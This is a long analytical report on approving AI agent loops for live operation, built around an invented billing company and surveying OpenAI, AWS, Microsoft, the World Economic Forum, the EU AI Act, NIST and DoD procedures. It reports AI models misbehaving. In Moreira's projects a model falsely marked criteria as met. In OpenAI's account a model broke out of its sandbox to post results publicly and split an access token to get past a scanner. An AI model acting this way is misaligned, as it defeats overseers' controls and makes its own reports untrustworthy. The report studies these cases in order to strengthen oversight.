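Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, would let the agent carry the evidence but not produce it. Suppose an agent wants to deploy software to production:

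1. The agent declares what it wants to do and receives a unique identifier for the request.
2. It asks three separate services for statements about the tests, the code review and the security scan. Each service signs its statement with a key that the agent doesn't hold, and includes the identifier and an expiry time.
3. A central program verifies the signatures and rejects any statement that is missing, expired or meant for another request.
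4. The program applies a fixed rule. The tests must have passed and covered at least 80% of the code, the code must have two approvals and no unresolved comments, and the scan must have found no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities. Otherwise the answer is no.

The agent can't forge a statement in this design, which so far exists only as a proof of concept. But a signature proves only who made a statement, and Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a compromised service could sign a false one. If the agent wrote the tests, the test service would truthfully report that the agent's work had passed the agent's own tests, so someone other than the agent has to design the checks as well as run them. The example also ends in an automatic decision, so the billing company would have to add a step that sends the verified statements to its signer.

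Signatures don't prevent selective reporting. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues require particular types of evidence, so ten weak documents can't replace one missing change approval, and leaving out a required document never makes the decision more permissive. An agent could still run an optional test five times and submit only the best result. To prevent this, the service that runs the tests should send every result directly to the signer's file.

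The same problem affects the loop's logs after it goes live. Cuneo and colleagues separate an agent's account of an action from the authoritative record, so that "payment sent" counts only if the payment system confirms it. For the billing loop, the list of changed records should come from the database. An agent can still find documents, draft a summary and point out gaps, as long as the signer can open the originals.

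### Three conditions and a person who can refuse

Good evidence settles only part of the question. AI-GRACE, the deployment method of Cuneo and colleagues, sets three separate conditions for deployment:

- **Technical support.** The organisation has demonstrated that the agent and the controls around it work for this use.
- **Permission.** The law, the organisation's contracts and its own policies allow the use.
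- **An accountable decision.** Someone accepts the residual risk and the arrangements for running the agent.

None of these guarantees the others. The billing loop might correct tax codes almost perfectly even though a large customer's contract forbids automated changes to its account. The lawyers might have no objection, but the database might have no way to restrict the loop to one field. Or the legal and technical conditions might both be met while nobody agrees to take responsibility for the bills the loop gets wrong.

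For technical support, AI-GRACE rates each capability the agent needs as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. "Not yet demonstrated" covers tools that a company has but hasn't evaluated for this use. In the paper's fictional bank, the existing payment service is sufficient for ordinary banking, but nobody has demonstrated its connection to the new assistant, and the controls on the assistant don't exist yet. The bank therefore authorises engineering and testing but not deployment.

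The three conditions also help decide who should receive the request. Engineers can report on technical support and compliance staff on permission, but the decision to accept the risk belongs with someone who will answer for the harm and can pay to prevent it. At the billing company this is probably the head of billing, who employs the clerks, handles the complaints and can reduce the loop's volume. The developers' manager would be a poor choice, because refusing might mean missing their own deadline. If the head of billing is away, the request should go to a named deputy or wait.

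### A completed decision record

AI-GRACE lists nine kinds of information that a company should keep about a deployment, from legal obligations and risks to operating limits and conditions for review. This information can stay in existing systems, but the signer needs a version that sets out the decision in a page or two. In the following record, the developers have completed 15 days of shadow running and asked for full operation. All names and figures are invented.

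| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approval of a limited rollout for missing tax codes; refusal of full operation |
| Signer | Ana Duarte, head of billing |
| Operator | Tom Reyes, on duty 08:00–18:00 daily, with a deputy; both can switch off the trigger |
| Exact loop | Release 1.3, a fixed combination of model, instructions, tools and access |
| Purpose | To supply missing tax codes so that the right customer pays the right amount |
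| Why an agent | In old records, a lookup table found only 55% of the codes because many addresses are incomplete |
| Technical support | In 30,000 shadow runs, the loop made 150 harmful errors (0.5%) and the clerks made 60 (0.2%). On the 12,000 records with missing tax codes, the loop made 12 (0.1%) and the clerks made 24 (0.2%) |
| Source of the evidence | The finance data team ran the comparison, and two senior clerks judged all 600 disagreements. Neither the developers nor the loop can edit the results |
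| Permission | The compliance officer confirmed on 24 March that contracts, privacy rules and tax law allow this use |
| Operating limits | Missing tax codes only; 20 records a day and 600 in total; write access to the tax-code field only; runs between 08:00 and 18:00 |
| Oversight | A clerk checks every correction before the company sends the invoice, which takes about 40 minutes a day |
| Checks not applied, and why | Payment tests, because the loop has no payment tool; a load test at 2,000 runs a day, because the limit is 20 |
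| Residual risk accepted | About 0.6 harmful corrections in 600, which the clerk may miss. Shadow running could not reveal mistakes that the loop and the clerks share, or what a correction does to an invoice |
| Reason for the refusal | On all other records, the loop made 138 harmful errors in 18,000 (0.8%) and the clerks made 36 (0.2%) |
| Period | 1–30 April; clerks follow the affected invoices until 31 May |
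| Immediate stop | A harmful error on an invoice already sent, a third harmful error found by the clerk, or a gap in the log |
| New decision needed | Any change to the loop or the tax rules, or any request for more records or other error codes |

Overall, the loop makes more harmful errors than the clerks, which would have supported a complete refusal. Only the breakdown by error code shows a task on which it does better. The stopping rule allows for some errors by chance. If the loop's true error rate on tax codes is 0.1%, the chance of three harmful errors in 600 corrections is only about 2%, so a third error would probably mean that something had changed.

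The record should include the refusal as well as the approval, so that the developers can see what they have to improve before they ask again and a later signer can see why the loop doesn't handle discounts.

### Approving autonomy one skill at a time

If the April rollout goes well, the developers will ask for more. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, describe how an agent could gain authority separately for each skill. It begins by observing people and producing nothing. It then writes drafts in isolation, later produces work that takes effect once a person approves it, and finally acts alone under monitoring. The first step up needs only a person's authorisation after a period of observation. Each later one has up to four conditions:

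- People corrected a smaller share of the agent's latest batch of work than of the batch three earlier.
- That share is below a fixed ceiling.
- If the company has a validated way to score quality, enough of the latest work reaches the required score.
- A person has explicitly authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded it.

The agent can't promote itself, however good its figures are. It is demoted automatically as soon as its correction rate rises too far or it encounters cases too different from familiar ones. Returning to the higher level requires a new authorisation.

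The billing company could treat each error code as a skill, so that approval for tax codes would not cover discounts. But it would have to change the first condition. As written, an agent that needed no corrections three batches ago can never be promoted, because no later batch can have fewer than zero corrections.

Weber and Taneja point out that a low correction rate may mean the agent is doing well or that the reviewer has stopped looking. They recommend monitoring the reviewer and occasionally planting known errors. At the billing company, someone could add two wrong corrections to the clerk's daily pile of 20 and see whether the clerk finds them.

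Weber and Taneja work for Pheo, a company developing this approach. Their small pilot didn't test the promotion rules. It used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and an AI model scored the quality of the answers.

### Enforcement outside the model

A written limit does little if the agent can ignore it. *IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) gives the most detailed account of enforcement. It describes an eight-phase method for building software with an AI model, in which a program outside the model, called a state machine, tracks the current phase. The model can't skip a phase. It can request to move on, but the program blocks the request if any of the phase's required exit criteria is unmet or the project violates an applicable safeguard.

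In the first versions, the model itself marked the criteria as met. One phase required a table of the flaws found in each part of the design. Across the early projects, the model marked this criterion as met, but the table almost never existed. Moreira then introduced two stricter kinds of criterion. A file criterion requires a named document to exist and have more than trivial content. A witness criterion requires a separate process to have observed an event. For example, the model can no longer mark the tests as passed, because only a process that watches the test runs is supposed to record that result.

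The method applies up to 19 checks to each design, such as security or the effect on users, and 12 of these apply only to certain projects. The model must give a written reason for each check it omits, so that a reviewer can dispute it. The row for omitted checks in the billing record serves the same purpose.

These criteria only test form, so a table with the right shape and worthless content would still pass, and people have to judge quality. Moreira therefore turns a rule into a gate only if software can check it mechanically and the rule has already failed in practice for a known reason.

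Moreira ran 12 projects to find out whether the 19 angles overlapped. In 4 of them, the process that watches test runs failed to record that the tests had passed, so the gate blocked finished work. In one case the process misread the wording of the test output, and in another it never started. In all four cases, the agent gave the process the output from a real run and disclosed that it had done so.

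Nobody had cheated, but the process would have accepted invented output just as readily. The formal records correctly showed that the tests had passed but omitted that the recording had failed, so an auditor reading only those records would have thought the gate had worked in all 12 projects. Moreira concludes that a gate that is harder to forge but still blocks finished work will leave agents stuck rather than make them honest. The gate should at least distinguish a failed test from one whose result it never received.

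Moreira's build of the software for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, lost most of its enforcement because Copilot at the time gave outside processes no way to observe the model's work or intervene in it. The model reported that it had met the criteria and completed the phases, and there was no independent way to verify this. Moreira withdrew the build in May 2026. A build for models that run on the user's own computer had the same restriction, but its state machine could still block a change of phase, and it remained available.

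This evidence is limited. Moreira designed the method and its software, ran the 12 projects and wrote the assessment, at one institute and with one model generating all the work. There was no control group, and the withdrawn build is a single observation. The gates also control software development, so their usefulness for a move into live operation is an inference. The inference is plausible because a go-live gate can fail in the same way if an agent can meet a condition just by claiming to have met it.

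For the billing company, the decision record would be the required file, and the signer's approval would be the witnessed event. The company's login system should record the approval when Duarte gives it. The sample script in Anthropic's playbook would not meet this standard because it accepts any approval value that isn't empty.

Moreira also found four cases in which the finished software broke a commitment recorded during design. All four were discovered by accident, because nothing in the method compared the software with its commitments. Each commitment needs a test that fails if the software breaks it. Before the April rollout, someone at the billing company should therefore try to break each operating limit by having the loop change a discount, correct a 21st record and start a run at midnight. The database or the scheduler should block every attempt.

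The people who approve the work need to check it too. In 11 of the 12 projects, Moreira ran the finished software or judged the results of the agent's own run. In the remaining project, Moreira approved the work without running it, and four defects surfaced afterwards.

### Withdrawing and reopening an approval

An approval can end while the loop is in the middle of a task. In Shajari's example, a trading agent's order is waiting in a queue. The agent received permission under version 41 of its limits, but new evidence has since led to a stricter version 42. If the program that submits orders treats the permission as final, it will carry out a trade that the agent is no longer allowed to make. It should compare the version numbers, reject the order and require a new authorisation.

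Telling the agent that its approval has changed helps but isn't enough. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), agents were told to make a change only while their approval was in force, and the experiment withdrew the approval or altered its conditions partway through. When a GPT model had a tool to check the approval's current status, it used the tool after the approval changed in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. To stop the rest, the system has to check the approval again at the moment it writes the change. For the billing loop, that check belongs in the database.

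Sometimes the approval should end even though the agent hasn't changed. Shajari distinguishes evidence that is still valid from evidence that still applies. If a market crashes, the earlier tests of a trading agent remain accurate, but they were run in calmer conditions. The agent's owner might lower its limits, require approval for each trade or restrict it to recommendations. If the tax rules change on 15 April, the billing company's shadow results will still be accurate for March but will provide little evidence about the new codes.

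Shajari's system links each piece of evidence to the assumptions behind it, so a change to one assumption reopens only the evidence that depends on it. For the billing company, a new tax rule would require new shadow runs but no new test of the database permissions. The signer would not have to reread the whole file after every change, provided someone had recorded the right assumptions. Shajari has tested the system only in simulated trading.

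During an incident, the operator should be able to switch off the loop immediately without asking anyone, but only the signer should be able to allow it to resume. The approval should also expire automatically. If Duarte hasn't renewed it by the end of 30 April, the loop's database account should stop working that night, and the clerks need to know that those records may come back to them in the morning.

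A month without incidents would support renewal only if someone would have noticed an incident, a condition that Cuneo and colleagues also set. That assumption is reasonable in April because a clerk checks all 20 corrections each day. At 2,000 corrections a day, with one reviewer reading 9% of them, a month without incidents would be much weaker evidence.

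## How AI laboratories, companies and public bodies take the decision

An AI laboratory normally lets its own staff use a new model before selling it. Staff may have it write code, run experiments or search company files, and its actions then affect colleagues who did not help build it. This internal use is already live operation in its effects, even though the laboratory has not released the model. OpenAI has published an account of one decision to allow internal use, which it had to reverse.

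### A model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use inside the company, then withdrew access after seeing behaviour that its earlier tests had missed.

One failure occurred in an internal evaluation, when the model publicly posted results that OpenAI had told it to post only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it followed the contest's instructions to submit entries on GitHub, a public site for code. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to block outside access, and then submitted its entry.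 OpenAI quickly closed the submission and the harm was slight, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that evaluated its work. A scanner detected an access token, which works like a password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran. It wrote openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A person approving one action at a time might have accepted each step, because only the sequence showed what the model was trying to do.

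OpenAI then turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. The user then reviews the paused session and may let the model continue. This is convenient, but it leaves the decision to the person who most wants the task finished.

To decide whether to restore access, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one of these, the model connected to several of its user's other machines without good reason and tried and failed to reach colleagues' machines. In another, it ran a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed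 out.

OpenAI gives no counts for the replay. The replay also tested the safeguards only on failures that OpenAI already knew about, so it is weak evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI still restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since. One day after that report, it announced the escape that reached Hugging Face. The escape happened in an evaluation, so it does not contradict the report, but approving one internal use was evidently little assurance that another was safe.

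### The pauses in August and September

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI later introduced a more restricted way to run code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training through trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other workloads were waiting for more secure environments.

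OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing by default is sensible, but the activity could still continue for about an hour, which is how long the earlier model needed to find a way out of its sandbox. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers.

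In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. In response, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and internal use involving tools for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that internal use of the models restarted the same day.

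During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the configuration of OpenAI's own services. They used these to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out harder routes, which a capable agent might find.

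Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses on 22 October. In a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. They could find and publish problems, but OpenAI made the decision to resume.

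A laboratory can also decide against release. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision to shelve the release does not determine whether staff may keep using the model.

### Who decides at a laboratory

OpenAI's account of the July case doesn't say who paused the model or restored access. Under the company's general rules, set out in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides. The framework sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level, which could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level, which could open new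 routes to severe harm, also needs them during development, before staff use it. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the 2024 text shows only how the company used to divide the responsibility. Naming the offices tells outsiders who is accountable for a decision, but it doesn't make those people independent, since a chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue.

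### AWS: stages and levels of approval

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes guidance for companies that run agents on its services. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* gives every agent one of five states:

1. development, with no live traffic;
2. pilot, with limited production use, closer monitoring and a check on costs;
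3. production, with full deployment;
4. deprecated, meaning due for removal, with no new connections to other systems;
5. decommissioned, with its resources and permissions removed.

Each change of state has its own criteria, tests and required approvals. AWS's pilot is a limited rollout, so the serious review should come before the pilot rather than before the later move to production.

AWS also wants each agent to have a named owner, a subject-matter expert who answers for its behaviour, performance and eventual retirement. A register records the agent's state, owner, capabilities and dependencies, which would help most during an incident when nobody remembers who built the agent. The company specifies separately which roles must approve each change of state, so the owner may not be the person who signs.

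Further changes to an agent need approval in proportion to their risk. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sets three levels:

| Risk | Examples | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor changes to the wording of a prompt, logging settings | Automated tests only |
| Medium | A new tool integration, a restructured prompt, different model settings | Automated tests and a colleague's review |
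| High | More autonomy, a new category of tool, a new model, altered safeguards | Automated tests and several approvers, including the technical lead and the business owner |

The automated tests always run first, so nobody spends time reviewing a change that has already failed. AWS reasons that a heavy process for every change would slow routine work and tempt people to bypass it in an emergency. That seems right, but the low level relies on someone recognising which changes are minor. Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code to keep its answers short also looked minor, but it reduced quality somewhat. People could also disagree about where medium ends and high begins. A tool that lets the billing loop issue refunds could count as one more integration or as a new category of tool, and it would go to the business owner only if it counted as a new category.

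AWS also plans for approvers who don't respond. After a set time, a riskier change goes to a backup approver, while a low-risk change may go through automatically. The scope of the automatic rule is unclear, since changes at the low level have no human approver. If a company applied it to medium-risk changes, one could go through unapproved because the colleague responsible was on holiday.

AWS recommends rolling back an agent automatically if its measured quality falls below a threshold after release, and testing the rollback procedure every quarter. It also recommends reviewing all agents quarterly to find those due for retirement. None of these recommendations sets a date when an approval expires, so a company could keep an agent running for years on its first approval.

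### Microsoft: approving the version that people will use

An approval is worth little if customers receive a different version of the agent from the one the company tested. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, an October 2026 guide to its Foundry platform for building and running agents, explains how this can happen by accident. Foundry sends users to the latest version of an agent by default, so a developer who uploads a new version for testing may put it into live operation just by creating it.

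Like Google, Microsoft separates deploying a version from releasing it to users, which it calls promotion. It recommends five steps:

1. Fix the version that users currently receive, before creating a new one.
2. Create the new version and record its exact identifier.
3. Test that version.
4. Have a person approve its promotion.
5. Promote the recorded version, without looking up the "latest" one again.

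The last step prevents the approval of one version from putting another into live operation. Suppose Duarte approves release 1.3 of the billing loop while a developer is uploading release 1.4. A script that promotes the latest version would put 1.4 into live operation based on evidence about 1.3. In the live projects behind the guide, Microsoft found that the requirement to promote only the tested version was easy to miss, though simple to state.

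A company that operates in several regions has to repeat the checks in each one. Regions can differ in their settings and in which models and tools are available, so Microsoft treats each region as a separate release. A billing loop approved for Germany might run in Brazil under the same name but without one of its tools.

A separate Microsoft description of a release pipeline includes human approval after testing and again before production. To roll back, the company switches users back to the previous version without redeploying anything. This is fast, but it restores only the agent, not the records that the faulty version changed.

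Several of the features covered in Microsoft's guidance, including some of the tools that evaluate agents, were still in preview when it appeared, and Microsoft doesn't recommend preview features for production workloads. Someone signing off a deployment might therefore ask whether the evaluation results came from a tool still in preview.

### The World Economic Forum's authorisation record

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consulting firm Capgemini, comes closest to the sign-off process set out for the billing company. Its central document is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, or ACAP, which authorises one agent system for one workflow. A company that uses the same agent for billing and for recruitment needs two profiles. Each has seven sections:

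- the agent's identity and scope;
- the workflow, users, systems, data and jurisdictions;
- what it may do, may do only under conditions, or may never do;
- the technical controls that enforce those limits;
- the evidence required for release and for any later increase in authority;
- monitoring, incidents and changes;
- approvals, review dates and the events that require a new authorisation.

The profile must pass two gates before the agent goes live. At the first, the deployment owner, who is accountable for the agent's results in the workflow, and the accountable risk owner approve the design. The team then builds the controls and tests the agent in a sandbox that resembles production. At the second gate, both owners sign again, along with security or compliance staff where the risk requires it. By then the controls must work in production, the test results must meet the agreed thresholds,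 and monitoring must be active. The evidence must relate to the exact configuration the company is about to release.

Having two owners reduces a conflict of interest that a single signer can't avoid. At the billing company, Duarte is responsible for any harm the loop causes, but she also benefits if it saves her clerks' time. A risk owner from outside her department would have less reason to overlook a doubtful result. The World Economic Forum advises companies to decide beforehand who settles disputes between the risk owner and the person running the agent. Otherwise, whichever of them has the nearer deadline may prevail.

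The playbook also covers agents that nobody planned to deploy, such as one that an employee builds for personal use and colleagues start to copy. The World Economic Forum would bring such an agent into the formal process when it starts to interact with company systems, work across teams or take consequential actions. These triggers closely match a definition of live operation based on effect. A company would still need a way to notice when one occurs, such as its list of issued credentials.

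When one agent calls another, the called agent may do only what both agents' profiles allow. For example, if a reporting agent that can only read data calls the billing loop, the loop may read records but not change them, even though it may change them when it works alone. Without this rule, an agent could gain authority by calling a more powerful one. Agents that each stay within their limits can still break a company's policies in combination, so the playbook treats agents that work together as one system for authorisation.

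Each organisation sets its own schedule for reviewing an ACAP, which has no universal expiry date. An incident or a change in the agent's scope, tools, authority or context can trigger a new authorisation between reviews. Any increase in authority needs new evidence and new signatures. The playbook also calls for the company to revoke the agent's access and hand over its tasks when retiring it.

The World Economic Forum based its advice on working groups, workshops and interviews, and calls the ACAP an early contribution that will need revision. It reports no comparison between companies that use the profile and companies that don't. Seven sections and two gates might be excessive for a loop that sorts internal bug reports, but the playbook lets organisations vary the detail with the risk.

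### How many companies let tests decide

A survey by the technology publication VentureBeat gives some idea of what companies say they do. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in August 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said their organisation allowed some production changes on automated test results alone, or was working towards this within a year. The figure was 75% in July.

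The August survey had 140 respondents, but 16% of their organisations had no autonomous agents, so the 56% is a share of the remaining 118 or so. It combines the 32% whose organisations already allowed such changes for specific low-risk agents or changes with the 24% whose organisations were still building towards it. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

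The two surveys are only loosely comparable because each drew on a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The share of respondents who made final purchasing decisions about AI rose from 44% to 53%. That can't explain the whole fall, because the figure also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, but other differences between the groups could have contributed. Even in a random sample, a result of 56% from 118 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

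Two other results are reasons to be cautious about inferring a trend. VentureBeat's June survey, as republished by Machine Learning Times, found that about two-thirds of the companies it counted allowed or were working towards unreviewed changes. If it used the same base as the later surveys, the share went from about 67% to 75% and then to 56% in three months, and companies rarely change their release rules that often. Reported use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. It seems more likely that the two surveys reached different kinds of company than that so many companies adopted the tools in a month.

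The August figures are more useful as a rough snapshot. About a third of these organisations already let some changes go live without human review, which is consistent with AWS's guidance for low-risk changes. Among respondents whose organisations test before deployment, 61% reported at least one agent or AI feature in the past year that had passed internal tests and then failed customers. This figure doesn't show whether a human reviewer would have caught the failures, or how often tests miss a fault, because a company that released 100 agents is counted even if only one failed.

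### The EU AI Act

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for AI systems apply once a supplier places a system on the market or puts it into service. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use for its intended purpose, either directly to the organisation that will use it or for the supplier's own use. A company that builds an agent for its own staff can therefore come under the Act without selling anything. Ordinary research and testing before either event fall outside the Act.

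Testing in real-world conditions has its own rules because it affects people before the system is formally in service. A provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority. In general, the people tested must give informed consent, qualified staff must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once for another six.

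The authority must approve the plan, but if it doesn't answer within 30 days, the Act treats the plan as approved unless national law rules out tacit approval. This keeps a slow office from blocking research, but a test on real people could begin before any official has read the plan.

Before putting a high-risk system into service, the provider must assess whether it conforms to the EU AI Act and draw up a signed declaration that gives the signer's name and function. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The signer attests that the system meets the legal requirements, not that a particular office should use it.

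The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, has separate duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act covers, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. None of these duties requires the deployer to sign a go-live decision, so a company could comply without anyone formally accepting the residual risk.

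The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. The billing loop probably falls into neither group. Its mistakes could still cost customers money, so the legal category is a poor guide to whether the company needs sign-off.

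### Federal systems and autonomous weapons in the US

US federal agencies have required a signed decision for information systems since long before agent loops existed. The main guide is the 2018 revision of NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37). It gives the decision to an authorising official, a senior person who takes responsibility for operating the system at an acceptable level of risk. Staff may prepare the file and negotiate over it, but the official can't delegate the decision or the signature.

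The file contains the security and privacy plans, reports on how well the controls work, and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official may authorise the system, authorise it with conditions, or refuse. Listing the weaknesses is a strength of the procedure, because the official knows about them when deciding and can hold the team to those dates.

An authorisation normally ends on a stated date. An agency with a sufficiently strong monitoring programme can replace that date with ongoing authorisation, in which the official reviews current evidence at set intervals and after significant events. This avoids a rush to rebuild the file every few years, but it depends on someone recognising that an event is significant. If an agency added an agent loop to a payroll system it had authorised years earlier, the technicians might regard the change as an update, although the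 system could now act in ways the official never considered.

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before fielding, whereas most procedures have only one decision. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

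In the first review, reviewers check whether the plan can meet the requirements, for example by letting commanders exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. In the second, they can use test results and a legal review. Separating the reviews keeps approval to build a weapon from becoming approval to use it. A company faces a similar problem when it has spent a year on an agent and nobody wants to refuse the launch. An early review can stop a poor idea before the company spends the money on it, and a second review can still block the launch.

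The directive exempts some systems, including certain operator-supervised defences, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. If an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environments change substantially, it needs both reviews again. This is more demanding than most commercial guidance.

### An international principle

The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) came out of a meeting in May 2026. Its more than 100 contributors from 13 countries include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles. The fourth, "validated deployment", is grouped under testing and deployment, and the principles on operation include human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent.

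The principle shows that people who disagree about much else in AI now agree on validation before deployment. It creates no legal duty, and Bengio and colleagues describe the main consensus as scientific advice on research, not policy. They also note that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and call for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use those methods.

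### Signatures, evidence and expiry

The procedures differ most in who takes responsibility and in how long an approval lasts.

| Procedure | Who approves | Main evidence | When approval ends or needs review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal access restored in 2026 | No person or body named | Replay of known failures | No end date given; OpenAI can pause access again |
| AWS | From automated tests alone up to a technical lead and a business owner | Automated tests, then human review for riskier changes | Quarterly reviews of all agents, without automatic expiry |
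| Microsoft | A person, for every release | Tests of the exact version in each region | Each new version needs its own approval |
| World Economic Forum | Deployment owner and risk owner | Tests of the released configuration, working controls and active monitoring | On the organisation's schedule and after material changes |
| EU AI Act, real-world test | National authority, possibly by silence | Testing plan | Six months, with one extension |
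| EU AI Act, high-risk system | A named person signs for the provider | Conformity assessment | After a substantial modification |
| NIST SP 800-37 | A senior official who can't delegate the decision | Plans, control assessments and known weaknesses | On a stated date, or through ongoing review |
| Directive 3000.09 | Three senior officials at each of two reviews | Plans first, then test results and a legal review | After substantial changes |

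The federal official has the clearest personal responsibility, and that of the World Economic Forum's two owners is nearly as clear. AWS's and Microsoft's guidance leaves companies to decide who fills each role and whether that person has real power to refuse. OpenAI has been unusually open about what went wrong, but outsiders can't tell who judged the repaired model safe enough to use again.

Much of the evidence comes from the organisation that wants to deploy the system. This is hard to avoid because the developers know the system best, but it makes independent checking valuable. The EU authority that reads a testing plan is outside the provider. METR and Redwood Research were also outside OpenAI, but they had no power to refuse.

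Most of the procedures reopen an approval when something changes, and only a few set an expiry date. Review after a change depends on someone noticing the change, so people can miss slow ones, such as a reviewer gradually ceasing to read. An expiry date leads to a review even if nobody has noticed a change, but it adds some unnecessary paperwork. Using both seems worthwhile for a first release, as in Duarte's approval.

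The procedures also differ in what happens when nobody decides in time. Under OpenAI's alert rule, teams that can't reach a conclusion within 30 minutes are expected to stop the activity. Under the EU's testing rule, a test may count as allowed if the authority reaches no conclusion within 30 days. AWS escalates its riskier changes to another person. This is probably the best model for a company whose signer is often away, provided the loop stays out of live operation until that other person answers.

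## Whether explicit sign-off makes the move safer

A signature doesn't correct a wrong discount. Sign-off can make a loop safer only by changing what the company lets the loop do, and the case for it rests on five premises:

1. The company can tell when the move into live operation happens.
2. The risk rises enough at that point to justify stopping for a decision.
3. The signer can judge the evidence.
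4. The signer can refuse in practice.
5. The approval stays valid while the loop runs.

### Can the company locate the move?

A company can usually date a planned move by the credential, schedule or audience that somebody has to give the loop first.

Continuous delivery complicates sign-off because teams release small changes as soon as they pass their tests. Friday's loop may differ from Monday's in a dozen ways, with no single launch to approve. *Implementing Technology Change*, a report by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, analysed over a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. The average firm made 35,000, or about 96 a day, so a manager who spent 15 minutes on each would need about 24 hours a day.

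The signer can avoid this by approving limits instead of versions. Duarte could allow any release that corrects only missing tax codes, handles at most 20 records a day and passes a fixed set of tests. A developer could then reword the prompt without asking her, but would still need her approval for a new model or tool. Users of coding agents do something similar when they approve a sandbox and let the agent act freely inside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that this cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, but cautions that the method works only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

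Under this arrangement Duarte never sees most versions and relies on the tests to catch a bad one. How much that matters depends on the limits. If a new version raised the harmful-error rate to 0.5% and the tests missed it, the loop would make one harmful error every ten days at 20 records a day, and ten a day at 2,000.

Approving limits doesn't help with moves that nobody planned, such as the escape that reached Hugging Face. Nobody knew there was anything to sign.

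### Does the risk justify a stop?

In live operation, an agent loop runs more often and affects real customers, and its faults take longer to find. Changes to live systems also cause a large share of serious failures. In the FCA's data, change activity caused 7.4% of the incidents that customers could see, but 24% of those that firms classed as high severity.

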